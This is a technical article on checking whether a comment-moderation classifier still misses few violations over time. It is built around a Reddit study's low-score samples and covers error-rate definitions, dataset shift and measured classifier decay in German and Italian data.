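# Checking whether a moderation classifier still misses few violations in later periods

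## The check and the Reddit study it comes from

A moderation classifier is a computer program that estimates whether a comment breaks a platform's rules. Platforms use classifiers because people post far more comments than moderators can read. Developers train the classifier on old comments with known outcomes, often whether moderators removed them. The classifier then scores each new comment, giving higher scores to comments that more closely resemble the removed ones. The operator sets a threshold, and comments that score at or above it are flagged. A person may review the flagged comments, or the platform may hide them immediately. Usually nobody looks again at comments below the threshold.

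A moderation classifier is trained on comments from one stretch of time, the base period, but it can stay in use for years afterward while slang, topics and rules change. To check whether it still misses few violations in a later period, auditors draw a low-score sample, which is a random sample of the newer comments that scored below the threshold, and people label those comments by hand. If the sample contains hardly any violations, the classifier appears to still miss few of them.

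A study of Reddit shows how such a check works and how easily its result can be misread. Reddit is a discussion site with thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated what share of the comments that had not been removed from the largest subreddits broke widely shared norms. They trained classifiers on comments from May 2016 to March 2017, then applied them to comments from that period and from the last three weeks of December 2020. Before relying on the 2020 figures, they labelled 400 comments from 2020 that the classifiers had scored low.

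### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A yes/no flag has four possible outcomes. A flagged comment is a true positive if it breaks the rules and a false positive if it is harmless. A comment below the threshold is a true negative if it is harmless and a false negative, or miss, if it breaks the rules. Six rates can be calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

| Rate | Definition | Other names |
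|---|---|---|
| Flagged share (q) | Fraction of all comments that the classifier flags | |
| Precision (p) | Fraction of flagged comments that are violations | Positive predictive value; "true positive rate" in Park and colleagues |
| Below-threshold violation rate (m) | Fraction of below-threshold comments that are violations | False omission rate; "false negative rate" in Park and colleagues |
| Recall | Fraction of all violations that the classifier flags | Sensitivity; true-positive rate in standard usage |
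| Miss rate | Fraction of all violations that fall below threshold, equal to 1 minus recall | False-negative rate in standard usage |
| Prevalence (π) | Fraction of all comments that are violations | |

An auditor can easily estimate precision and m directly by having someone read a random sample of flagged comments or of comments below the threshold. Recall and the miss rate are harder to estimate because their denominator is the total number of violations, which is unknown, so the auditor has to calculate them from the other rates.

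Lowering the classifier's threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision, because the classifier flags more violations but also more non-violations. Park and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold and relied on human readers to remove the false positives.

### From removed comments to a flag

The training data came from an earlier study, *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recorded public Reddit comments as users posted them and requested each one again 24 hours later. If a moderator had removed a comment, Reddit returned "removed" in place of the text, and the researchers recovered the original from their log. They collected about 4.6 million removed comments this way. They then dropped messages posted by Reddit's moderation bot. They also dropped more than a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often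 remove every reply to an offending comment whether or not the replies broke a rule. After they also excluded non-English communities and those with fewer than 5,000 removals, 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 subreddits remained.

A removal shows that a moderator objected, but it does not show why. To find out which objections most communities shared, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, took a classifier for each of the 100 subreddits and picked out the removed comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers predicted their own subreddit would remove. They grouped these comments by topic with software, and three annotators named the norm behind each topic. Eight "macro norms" came out of this. In the wording of Park and colleagues, who broadened some of the definitions, they prohibit:

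- misogynistic or vulgar slurs
- inflammatory political claims
- bigotry
- verbal attacks on Reddit or particular subreddits
- pornographic links
- personal attacks
- abuse and criticism of moderators
- telling someone that they are too sensitive

Park and colleagues count a comment as a violation if it breaks at least one of these. A comment that breaks only a local rule, such as a joke in a science forum that bans jokes, does not count.

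Three of the 100 subreddits no longer existed when Park and colleagues began, so they built 97 classifiers. They trained each one on a single subreddit's removed comments and an equal number of its surviving comments, newly collected from archives of the same months. They used 70% of the data for training and split the rest evenly between a validation set, for tuning, and a test set. The classifiers were small neural networks that turned the words of a comment into lists of numbers, averaged the lists (which discards word order), and produced an output between 0 and 1. An output of 0.5 or more was a prediction that the subreddit would remove the comment.

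Individually, these classifiers were not very good. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.3 out of 100. Predicting removal for every comment would score about 67 on data where half the comments are removals. The pipeline therefore relies on combining the classifiers' predictions. Park and colleagues ran all 97 classifiers on every comment and called the number that predicted removal the agreement score. A comment was flagged if its score was 80 or higher.

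Chandrasekharan and colleagues had already pointed out that moderators do not see everything, so some of the surviving comments in the training data should have been removed. A classifier learns from those examples that such comments are acceptable. Where moderators regularly overlook some kind of violation, the classifiers will probably tend to give it low scores too, leaving it below the threshold.

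For the last stage, Park and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label the flagged comments. The workers trained on 30 practice comments with known answers, and only those who agreed well enough with the researchers on the last ten could continue. Three workers read each comment without the surrounding conversation, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. The study used 32 labelled flagged comments per subreddit for 2016–2017 and eight per subreddit for 2020. About one in five flagged comments was a violation.

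This stage can correct only false positives. Crowd workers never saw violations that scored below 80, so the case for the pipeline depends on there being few of them.

### The 2016–2017 check and the 2020 re-check

To test the threshold, the study's first author, Joon Sung Park, labelled 1,000 comments from the validation set. He took 400 with agreement below 80 and 200 from each of three higher bands, rather than sampling in proportion to their numbers on Reddit. For the later period, the researchers labelled 400 more comments, all with agreement below 80. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

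| Period | Agreement score | Comments labelled | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Below 80 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| 2016–2017 | 80 to 84 | 200 | 19 | 9.5% |
| 2016–2017 | 85 to 89 | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 2016–2017 | 90 or more | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| 2020 | Below 80 | 400 | 5 | 1.25% |

The base-period rows are good evidence that the score is informative. Violations become more common in each higher band, with a large step at the threshold. Part of that step comes from the width of the bottom band, which includes every comment from 0 to 79. Comments in the high seventies may well be violations much more often than the band's 1% average.

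The comparison between periods is four comments against five. Park and colleagues took it as a replication and concluded that "our overall pipeline still remains robust even for the newer comments". A difference of one comment is no sign of decline, but a real decline could easily go undetected in samples of this size.

They were more guarded in discussing limitations, where they wrote that the classifiers could introduce bias or "stale outputs", partly because the training data was a few years old. They thought the classifiers' continued high recall and the human review of flagged content largely addressed this. But reviewing flagged content does not help with misses, and the only direct evidence that recall stayed high in 2020 is the sample of 400.

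The age of the data still matters because researchers continue to use it. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on a moderation system that combines several small language models, relies on the 2016–2017 removals for its evaluation.

### Two rates with one name

Park and colleagues call the 1% and the 1.25% a "false negative rate". They define the term in symbols as P(violating | not flagged), the probability that a comment is a violation given that the classifier did not flag it. That is m. In standard usage the false-negative rate is P(not flagged | violating), the probability that the classifier fails to flag a comment given that it is a violation. That is the miss rate. The two have the same numerator, the number of missed violations. But m divides it by all the comments below threshold, most of them harmless, while the miss rate divides it by all the violations. (Their "true positive rate" is likewise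 P(violating | flagged), which is precision. The standard true-positive rate is recall.)

The below-threshold violation rate and the miss rate can differ greatly when violations are rare. In its first public estimate, which Park and colleagues cite for comparison, Facebook said that about one in every 1,000 views of content was of hate speech. If one comment in 1,000 is hate speech, a classifier that flags nothing has a below-threshold violation rate of only 0.1% but a miss rate of 100%.

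Getting from m to the miss rate takes two more numbers, the flagged share and the precision. Violations are either above the threshold or below it, so prevalence is the sum of two parts:

π = qp + (1 − q)m

The second part is the missed violations, as a fraction of all comments. Dividing it by the total gives

miss rate = (1 − q)m / [qp + (1 − q)m]

Park and colleagues supply usable figures for one community, r/videos, a forum for sharing video clips. In an example from their calculations the classifiers flagged 1,249 of 5,000 comments, with a precision of about 0.2 and an m of about 0.01. Rounded, that is q = 25%, p = 20% and m = 1%. For 10,000 comments the counts are:

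| | Violations | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Below threshold | 75 | 7,425 | 7,500 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is 5.75%. Of the 575 violations, 75 fall below the threshold, so the miss rate is 13% and recall is 87%. Only one in a hundred comments below the threshold is a violation, but there are three times as many comments below it as flagged comments, so even this low rate produces a substantial number of misses.

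The table also gives a better baseline for m than zero. If the classifier had flagged 2,500 comments at random, the rest would have contained violations at the overall rate of 5.75%. The actual rate was 1%, about a sixth of that, so the classifier does much better than chance, though it falls well short of catching nearly all violations.

How much a given m matters depends heavily on the other two numbers:

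| Flagged share (q) | Precision (p) | m | Prevalence (π) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 1% | 5.75% | 13% |
| 25% | 20% | 1.25% | 5.94% | 16% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | 3.25% | 23% |
| 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 5% |

If nothing else changed, the rise in m from 1% to 1.25% between the two periods would raise the miss rate from 13% to 16%. Changes in the flagged share or the precision can move the miss rate by more than that even if m stays the same, so an auditor who re-measures only m in a later period has not re-measured the miss rate.

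In their introduction, Park and colleagues state that their classifiers identify macro norm violations "with recall at 0.99". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With a precision of 20% and an m of 1%, recall reaches 0.99 only if the classifiers flag about 83% of all comments, which would put prevalence near 17%. In the r/videos example, they flag a quarter. Park and colleagues don't report the flagged share for all 97 subreddits together, so the overall recall can only be estimated. Their prevalence estimate of 6.25% for 2016–2017, combined with the same precision and m, implies a flagged share of about 28% and a miss rate of about 12%, or a recall of roughly 88%.

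The study does not explain where 0.99 comes from. It is most likely 1 minus the 1% labeled the false negative rate. That subtraction would give recall if the 1% were the standard false-negative rate, but it is m, so the result is the share of below-threshold comments that are harmless, a different measure that makes the classifier look much better.

Park and colleagues remark that their low rate matches what earlier researchers found with a similar approach. They cite *Crossmod* (2019), which describes a Reddit moderation tool that also pools classifiers from many communities. Four moderators reviewed comments drawn at random from existing threads in two large subreddits, and by their judgement the tool's recall was over 87.5%. The moderators were deciding what they would remove, which is not quite the same as applying the eight norms, so the closeness to 87% is partly luck. Still, recall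 of around 87% is more believable for this family of classifiers than 99%.

Lawyers have had the same confusion. In large lawsuits, software ranks documents by likely relevance and people read only the top of the list. A common test is to sample the unread documents. *Review validation statistics*, from the software company Relativity, defines the "elusion rate", a third name for m, as the percentage of uncoded documents predicted to be non-relevant that are in fact relevant.

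*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by Douglas Forrest for ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a hypothetical case. Reviewers have marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and 4 million remain unread. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, or 2%. Even this low rate implies 80,000 relevant documents among the 4 million unread, so estimated recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%.

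Forrest then supposes that someone also samples the documents people did read. A tenth of those marked relevant are not, and two fifths of those marked irrelevant are relevant, which adds 300,000 lost documents and lowers recall to 37%. Forrest works for an e-discovery firm and has advised plaintiffs who wanted stricter testing, and he chose the error rates to make his point. His arithmetic is still sound, and it also applies to Reddit. If a majority of crowd workers wrongly clear a flagged comment, that violation is also left out of the count and cannot be found by sampling below the threshold.

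### What the paper leaves unclear

The size of the base-period sample is uncertain. Park and colleagues first describe the check as using 1,000 comments, including 400 below the threshold. But when they explain how they calculated their confidence intervals, they say the check used 1,000 comments that were all non-flagged. Both passages are the same in the copy of the paper on Seering's website, so the inconsistency is not a printer's error.

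They cannot have used the sample exactly as first described, because 103 of those 1,000 comments (10.3%) were violations, and their calculations use about 1%. Perhaps they labelled a further set of low-scoring comments without describing it, or applied the 1% to the wrong sample size. The 1% is based on either four violations in 400 comments or ten in 1,000, and the estimate is less certain if it comes from the smaller sample.

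The later passage adds that the rate was a "consistent" 1% across ten randomly chosen subreddits, and the researchers applied a single m to all 97 on that basis. If the sample was 400 comments spread evenly over the ten subreddits, each contributed 40, and a 1% rate would mean an expected 0.4 violations per subreddit. Even with 100 comments each, the expected number would be one. Counts that small could not reveal a subreddit where the true rate was two or three times higher.

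It is also unclear whether the base-period sample included comments that moderators had removed. The sample came from the validation set, which the researchers had balanced so that half the comments were removed ones, but in the later passage they call the comments "unmoderated", meaning that they had survived. The study's prevalence estimates concern surviving comments, and the 2020 sample probably consisted of those too, although Park and colleagues do not say so. If the base-period sample included removed comments, they probably raised its violation rate. The true rate for surviving comments in 2016–2017 would then have been below 1%, and the rise to 1.25% by 2020 would be larger than it looks.

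How the 400 comments from 2020 were spread over Reddit also matters. Park and colleagues describe them as "randomly sampled across the study subreddits", which could mean about four from each community or a draw in proportion to traffic, in which the busiest forums would dominate. The two designs estimate different averages if m varies between communities.

Park alone labelled the base-period sample, so his labels for it can't be compared with a second reader's. (In a pilot on 194 other comments, his labels agreed well with the crowd's.) The paper identifies those who labelled the 2020 sample only as "we". They were almost certainly one or more of the researchers, because the crowd workers didn't label enough comments to have covered the 400 in that sample. Of the 4,850 comments the crowd labelled, 3,880 were the flagged comments for the two periods and 964 were removed comments used to estimate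 moderation rates, which leaves only six. If a colleague of Park's labelled the 2020 sample, the change of reader could explain some of the difference between 1% and 1.25%, or some of the similarity.

Outsiders cannot easily settle any of this. Park and colleagues released their code for collecting removed comments and all 97 trained classifiers, noting that the classifiers are meant only to flag comments, not to make final decisions. Their description of the release lists no labelled samples. Another team could run a new check by scoring new Reddit comments with the same classifiers, but it would have to label those comments itself and could not recount the original four and five.

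## Why an error rate can change when the classifier does not

A classifier that nobody retrains gives the same comment the same score in 2020 as in 2016, but its error rates can still change because they also depend on which comments people post and which of those comments count as violations. (A company that hosts a classifier for others can change it without notice, but that is a separate problem.)

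### What can change between periods

The r/videos example, with 10,000 comments and a recall of 87%, can serve as the base period. The classifier's false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless comments that it flags, is 2,000 out of 9,425, or 21%.

Suppose a later check finds that m has risen from 1% to 1.7%. At least three different changes could explain it:

| | q | p | m | π | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
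| Base period | 25% | 20% | 1% | 5.75% | 13% |
| More violations | 27.3% | 29.6% | 1.7% | 9.3% | 13% |
| Wider rule | 25% | 20% | 1.7% | 6.25% | 20% |
| Rewording | 24.5% | 18.4% | 1.7% | 5.75% | 22% |

When violations of the same kinds as before become more common, the classifier still flags 87% of violations and 21% of harmless comments. It has not become worse, and m rises only because violations make up a larger share of comments, including those below the threshold. When the platform widens its rule to ban something it used to allow, 50 comments below the threshold become violations although their text and scores are the same. When people expect the classifier to flag their comments, they reword 50 violations so that it scores them low but readers still understand them.

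An auditor cannot distinguish these cases from a low-score sample alone. The auditor can measure the flagged share without labeling more comments, but a fall from 25% to 24.5% could easily be ordinary variation in what people post. Precision is more informative, but measuring it requires labeling flagged comments as well.

Events on Reddit give reason to expect several of these changes between the two study periods. In June 2020 Reddit adopted new rules on hate speech and banned about 2,000 subreddits (Vanian, *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*, 2020). One of them, r/The_Donald, was among the three subreddits that Park and colleagues had to drop. Most of the banned communities were already inactive, according to WHYY's *Reddit bans the_donald, forum of nearly 800,000 Trump fans, over abusive posts*, so the bans may have removed less activity than their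 number suggests. Later that year Reddit said it had banned nearly 7,000 communities in total and reported an 18% drop in users posting hateful content, according to The Verge's *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content* (2020). That figure counts users across the whole site, so it does not directly measure prevalence in the 97 subreddits.

Park and colleagues applied the same eight norms in both periods, so Reddit's new rules did not change the study's definition of a violation. People's reading of a norm such as "bigotry" could still have changed over four years.

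New topics and vocabulary have less predictable effects. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, listed words that first appeared in a German newspaper's comments after October 2019. "Corona" occurred 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. The Reddit classifiers learned their word representations entirely from 2016–2017 comments, so they had learned nothing about the pandemic sense of such a word. If a violation depends on a new word, the classifiers have to score it on the other words in the comment, which may look harmless. But new topics also bring new harmless comments, some of which may happen to resemble old violations. Recall and the false-positive rate can therefore move in either direction, and the other rates with them. (The next section covers how much accuracy classifiers have lost in practice.)

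Researchers have names for these changes, though they use them inconsistently. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, distinguish three main types:

- In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the texts within each class keep the same make-up.
- In covariate shift, people write different texts, but any given text is as likely to be a violation as before.
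- In concept shift, the definition of the class changes.

Justen and colleagues divide drift more simply into "real" drift, a change in what moderators consider abusive, and "virtual" drift, a change in what people write. Their examples of real drift are new hate speech regulations and a manager's decision to restrict fewer comments. They expect virtual drift, which includes changes in prevalence, to be more common.

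A rule change is the hardest kind of change to deal with. González and colleagues simulated one using Amazon reviews. They trained six methods to estimate the share of positive reviews, then changed the number of stars a review needed to count as positive. All six methods did worse the further the cut-off moved, because the text of the reviews stayed the same and nothing in it showed that the definition had changed. After a rule change, someone has to label new examples under the new definition.

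### Two assumptions about what stays the same

An auditor who applies base-period figures to a later period without new labels has to assume that something stayed the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares two such assumptions.

Assuming a **stable calibration curve** means assuming that P(violation | score), the share of comments with a given score that are violations, has not changed since the base period. If 28% of comments with a particular score were violations then, 28% still are, however many comments now get that score. An auditor who accepts this can estimate the number of violations in a later period by multiplying the number of comments at each score by the old probability and adding up the results. Wu and Resnick call this the probabilistic estimator.

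Under the assumption of **stable score distributions within each class**, violations as a group have the same distribution of scores as before, and so do harmless comments (P(score | violation) and P(score | harmless) are unchanged). The auditor can then fit a mixture model by finding the mixture of the two old distributions that best reproduces the later period's scores. The proportion of violations in that mixture is the estimate of prevalence.

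For a classifier with a single threshold, recall and the false-positive rate carry over if the score distributions are stable. A stable calibration curve almost ensures that p and m carry over, but both are averages over many scores, so they can change if the mix of scores changes. In Park and colleagues' base-period check, violations were about three times as common in the highest band of flagged comments as in the lowest. If flagged comments shifted toward the lowest band, precision would fall even if the calibration curve stayed the same.

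When prevalence changes, the calibration curve and the score distributions within each class usually can't both stay the same. Suppose prevalence falls from 5.75% to 4.28% and the score distributions within each class don't change. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a comment with any given score is a violation then fall by about 27%. A score that used to mean a 28% chance of a violation now means about 22%, so the calibration curve has moved.

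The choice between the assumptions can matter a good deal even for a small change. Suppose the r/videos classifiers flag 24% of comments in a later period instead of 25%. If p and m are still 20% and 1%, prevalence is

0.24 × 20% + 0.76 × 1% = 5.6%

If recall and the false-positive rate are still 87% and 21.2%, prevalence is

(24% − 21.2%) / (87% − 21.2%) = 4.2%

From the same observation, the first calculation gives almost no change in prevalence and the second gives a fall of about a quarter. If the flagged share fell to 20%, the first would give a prevalence of 4.8% and the second would give a negative number, which an analyst would report as zero. Wu and Resnick describe this as a general pattern. Assuming a stable curve damps changes in the scores and keeps every estimate between the curve's lowest and highest values, whereas assuming stable distributions within each class exaggerates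 changes, sometimes pushing the estimate to 0% or 100%.

### Why "the language stayed the same" is not enough

Little change in the language is not enough to show that m is stable. Even if readers would judge every possible comment exactly as they did before, and the classifier would give it the same score, neither stability assumption would follow.

Many different comments receive the same score. The calibration curve at that score is an average over them:

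P(violation | score) = Σ P(violation | text) × P(text | score)

The sum runs over all texts. P(violation | text) is fixed by assumption, but P(text | score) depends on what people are posting. Suppose two types of comment both get an agreement score of 60, and 2% of the first type and 10% of the second are violations. If the first type makes up 90% of comments at that score, 2.8% of comments at that score are violations. If the two types later become equally common, the rate rises to 6%, even though the readers and the classifier behave as before.

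This affects m even more, because m averages over everyone's comments with scores from 0 to 79. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves that p and m carry over under every possible change in what people write only if the flag contains all the information in the text that bears on whether a comment is a violation. The result excludes kinds of text that never occurred in the base period. If the flag did contain all this information, every flagged comment would have the same probability of being a violation, and all comments below the threshold would likewise share one probability. The Reddit classifiers clearly fail this condition, since the violation rate differs so much between bands of flagged comments. Both p and m could still stay the same under a particular change, but an auditor cannot count on it.

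The other assumption fails for a similar reason. The scores that violations receive depend on which texts make up the violations, and by Bayes' rule

P(text | violation) = P(violation | text) × P(text) / P(violation)

If people start posting different texts, P(text) changes, and usually the mix of violations does too. This probably happened on Reddit, where inflammatory political claims fell from 30% of the violations categorised by Park and colleagues' pipeline in 2016–2017 to 14% in 2020, while personal attacks rose from 49% to 62%. The 2020 figures are imprecise, and the paper does not report recall for each kind of violation. But if the classifiers caught 95% of political violations and 80% of all others, a fall in the political share from 30% to 14% would raise the miss rate from 15.5% to about 18%, even though the classifiers were just as good at catching each kind.

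Whether either assumption is reasonable depends partly on how the labels are produced. Wu and Resnick give the example of product reviews. A reviewer decides whether to recommend a product before writing the review, so the label comes before the words. If reviewers who recommend a product and those who don't each keep writing the same sorts of reviews, the score distribution within each class stays stable. If the label is instead other customers' judgment of whether the review is helpful, the words come first, which favours a stable calibration curve but does not guarantee one.

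Wu and Resnick think many social media labels, such as whether readers find a comment toxic, are of the second type. This seems right for the Reddit study, where crowd workers judged the text of each comment in isolation. But deliberate attackers start with an aim and choose words to suit it, so real moderation data probably contains both types.

Newer methods still depend on assumptions of this kind. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a method for estimating new class frequencies from unlabelled data, which assumes that the distribution of texts within each class stays the same. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) warns that a classifier calibrated on one distribution is unlikely to stay calibrated on another.

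### What a wrong assumption costs

Wu and Resnick ran simulations to measure how much a wrong assumption distorts the prevalence estimate. They generated a base dataset and a later dataset of 20,000 items each, keeping either the score distributions within each class or the calibration curve the same in both. They did this for a strong classifier, whose scores separated the classes well, and a weak one, whose scores separated them poorly. They then labelled up to 2,000 base items, estimated the later prevalence under each assumption, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

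| What really stayed fixed | Classifier | True prevalence, base → later | Estimate assuming a stable curve | Estimate assuming stable distributions within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions within classes | Strong | 20% → 60% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Distributions within classes | Weak | 20% → 60% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% → 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% → 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

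The weak classifier gave good estimates under the right assumption and very inaccurate ones under the wrong assumption. In one case, prevalence tripled to 60%, but the estimate was only 24%, close to the base level. In the other, prevalence rose by about two points to 33%, but the estimate was 98%.

The weak classifier's calibration curve helps explain the 98%. The chance of being positive rose only from about 27% at the lowest score to 38% at the highest, so even a large increase in high scores meant few extra positives. But the mixture model was based on the assumption that scores could shift only because the classes had become more or less common. Under that assumption, the shift could be explained only if nearly everything was now positive.

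With the strong classifier, the wrong assumption made the result seven points worse in one case and three points worse in the other. When a score almost determines whether an item is positive, the two assumptions can't lead to very different results.

Confidence intervals did not reveal the error. The 95% interval for the estimate of 24% ran from 22.6% to 25.7%, far below the true 60%. The interval accounted only for chance in which items were sampled, so more labels from the base period would have narrowed it around the wrong value.

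González and colleagues found the same conflict in real text. They compared a method that averages the classifier's probabilities, and so relies on the calibration curve, with one that re-estimates class frequencies, assuming that each class is stable. When only the share of positive reviews changed, by 50 percentage points, the averaging method was wrong by about 16 points on average and the re-estimating method by less than 3. When they trained both methods on electronics reviews and applied them to book reviews, with half the reviews positive in each set, the averaging method was wrong by 6.5 points and the re-estimating method by 20. They concluded that no existing method handles every kind of shift, and that there is no general way to tell reliably which kind has occurred.

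The Reddit classifiers look more like the weak case than the strong one, because they flag about a fifth of harmless comments, and even in the highest band most comments are not violations. The simulated changes were mostly much larger than any reported for Reddit, so errors of 36 or 65 points are unlikely there. But an estimate for 2020 that relied on 2016–2017 error rates could easily be wrong by more than the change it was meant to measure. Park and colleagues were therefore right to label new comments from 2020, both above and below the threshold.

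### How a steady m can hide a worse classifier

New labels below the threshold remove the need to assume that m is stable. They do not show whether the classifier catches the same fraction of violations, because m also depends on prevalence:

m / (1 − m) = [π / (1 − π)] × [miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)]

When violations are rare, m is roughly proportional to prevalence. If prevalence falls and the classifier is as good as before, m should fall too. If m stays the same instead, that is a sign that the classifier has gotten worse.

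Park and colleagues estimated that prevalence fell from 6.25% to 4.28% between the two periods. The table below starts from the r/videos figures, lowers prevalence to 4.28%, and holds the false-positive rate at 21.2%:

| | π | m | Miss rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base period | 5.75% | 1% | 13% | 87% |
| Later, recall unchanged | 4.28% | 0.73% | 13% | 87% |
| Later, m unchanged | 4.28% | 1% | 18% | 82% |
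| Later, m as reported for 2020 | 4.28% | 1.25% | 22% | 78% |

With the same recall, m would have fallen to about 0.7% in the later period. An auditor who found 1% again would probably report no change, even though the miss rate had risen from 13% to 18%. An auditor could also wrongly conclude that the classifier had got worse, because m would rise to about 2.1% with no loss of recall if violations became twice as common.

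The figures for the whole Reddit study suggest a decline of similar size. If the overall flagged share, which the paper does not report, was 25% in both periods, as in the r/videos example, then missed violations were 0.75 × 1% = 0.75% of all comments in 2016–2017 and 0.75 × 1.25% = 0.94% in 2020. Dividing these by the reported prevalences gives miss rates of 12% and 22%.

These results do not depend much on the flagged share being 25%. The 2020 miss rate would be about 1.8 times the earlier one for any flagged share that was the same in both periods. To keep the miss rate at 12%, the classifiers would have had to flag about 59% of comments in 2020. At the reported prevalence, only about 6% of those flagged comments would have been violations, far below the one in five that Park and colleagues give for their pipeline.

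Heavier moderation could explain a little of the rise in the miss rate. The study covers comments that moderators left up, and the share of violations they removed went from about 5% to 11%. If the classifiers would have flagged all the extra comments removed, then the violations left up would include a larger share that the classifiers miss, but this would raise the miss rate only from 12% to about 13%.

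Sampling error could explain much more. The two values of m are based on only four and five violations. At the 0.73% expected from an equally good classifier, a sample of 400 would contain three violations on average, and five or more about one time in six. The prevalence estimate for 2020 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 6.3%. Park and colleagues' samples are therefore too small to show whether the miss rate nearly doubled or did not change at all.

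## How much text classifiers have lost on later data

Researchers usually test a classifier with a random split, holding out a random part of their data and training on the rest, so the training and test comments come from the same months. In use, a classifier has to judge comments written after its training data ended, which is harder. Researchers can imitate this with a chronological split, training on the earlier comments and testing on the later ones. The difference between the scores on the two splits estimates how much performance the classifier loses over time.

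Most studies report that gap in F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (here on a scale from 0 to 100):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is a poor guide to the share of violations a classifier misses. When violations become rarer, precision falls even if the classifier handles every kind of comment as well as before, and so F1 falls too. Many studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for harmless comments, which is an even less reliable guide to the miss rate.

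### German news comments before and during the pandemic

Justen and colleagues used 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had read every comment before publication and rejected 16,850, or about 6.5%. The researchers randomly discarded accepted comments until they had equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones. They reduced each comment to weighted counts of common words and word pairs, then used an automated tool to choose and combine conventional classifiers.

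They then trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments and tested both on the same comments from November 2019 to June 2020. One learned only from comments that came before the test period. The other learned from the whole 20 months, so about a third of its training data came from the test period. Overall F1 was 59.0 for the first and 63.2 for the second. The monthly scores show when the gap opened:

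| Test month | F1, earlier data only | F1, whole-period data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
| January 2020 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 1.0 |
| February 2020 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 4.3 |
| March 2020 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 11.7 |
| June 2020 | 47.3 | 57.2 | 9.9 |

The gap averaged about 4 points up to February and about 10 from March, when COVID-19 dominated the news. But the classifier with some same-period data also lost 12 points between November and June. Old training data may explain part of that loss too, since two thirds of that classifier's training comments predated the test period. The later comments may also have been harder to classify, or the mix of abusive and clean comments may have changed.

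In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on all the others. The classifiers lost up to 31 points of F1 on blocks later than their training data, but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that news stories build on older ones, so later comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary, while earlier comments lack words that came into use later.

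It is harder to tell from these results how much abuse the classifier missed. Justen and colleagues report that recall for the classifier with only earlier data fell from 66.1% to 60.5% between November and June, far less than the 18-point fall in F1. These figures must be averages over both classes, because the F1 for a single class always lies between its precision and its recall, and the June F1 of 47.3% is below both the precision (60.4%) and the recall (60.5%). The June recall therefore doesn't show that the classifier still caught most of the abuse.

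If the averages give the two classes equal weight, the June figures imply that the classifier got about 89% of one class right and about 32% of the other, and that the first class made up roughly a quarter of the test comments. The figures don't show which class was the abusive one, so the miss rate for abusive comments could have been about 11% or about 68%.

### Italian tweets, where F1 fell and recall rose

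The loss that later papers cite most often comes from an Italian study by Florio and colleagues (2020). Justen and colleagues describe it as the only earlier work they knew of on abusive language, and report that two classifiers in the study lost 22.7 and 28.4 points of F1 within six months of test data. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), a lexicon of everyday words that have acquired a hateful meaning, still cites the study as evidence of sharp degradation.

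The numbers are right. The Italian team trained both classifiers on about 11,000 tweets, dating from 2015 to 2017, and tested them on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each, from September 2018 to February 2019. The tweets concerned immigrants, Muslims and Roma. One classifier was a version of BERT, a language model that learns from large amounts of general text before anyone trains it for a particular task. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that draws a dividing line between two classes. The first and last months look like this (the flagged share and m are calculated from the published rates):

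| | Hateful share | Flagged share | Precision | Recall | F1 | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, September 2018 | 32.5% | 29% | 60% | 54% | 55.7 | 21% |
| BERT, February 2019 | 8.6% | 28% | 22% | 71% | 33.0 | 3.5% |
| SVM, September 2018 | 32.5% | 40% | 49% | 60% | 54.0 | 22% |
| SVM, February 2019 | 8.6% | 38% | 16% | 69% | 25.6 | 4% |

Recall rose for both classifiers. F1 fell because hateful tweets had become much rarer in the samples, which sharply reduced precision. If both classifiers had kept exactly their September recall and false-positive rate, the lower share of hateful tweets alone would have reduced F1 to about 32 for BERT and 25 for the SVM, almost exactly their actual scores. The best-known figures for how fast hate speech classifiers decay therefore show hardly any decay once the changing mix of tweets is taken into account.

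The Italian team suspected that annotation quality had declined, because the examples in the annotators' guidelines came from earlier years. If annotators missed newer forms of hate, the true hateful share in February was higher than 8.6%, and recall was probably lower than the table shows.

### When the share of violations stays the same

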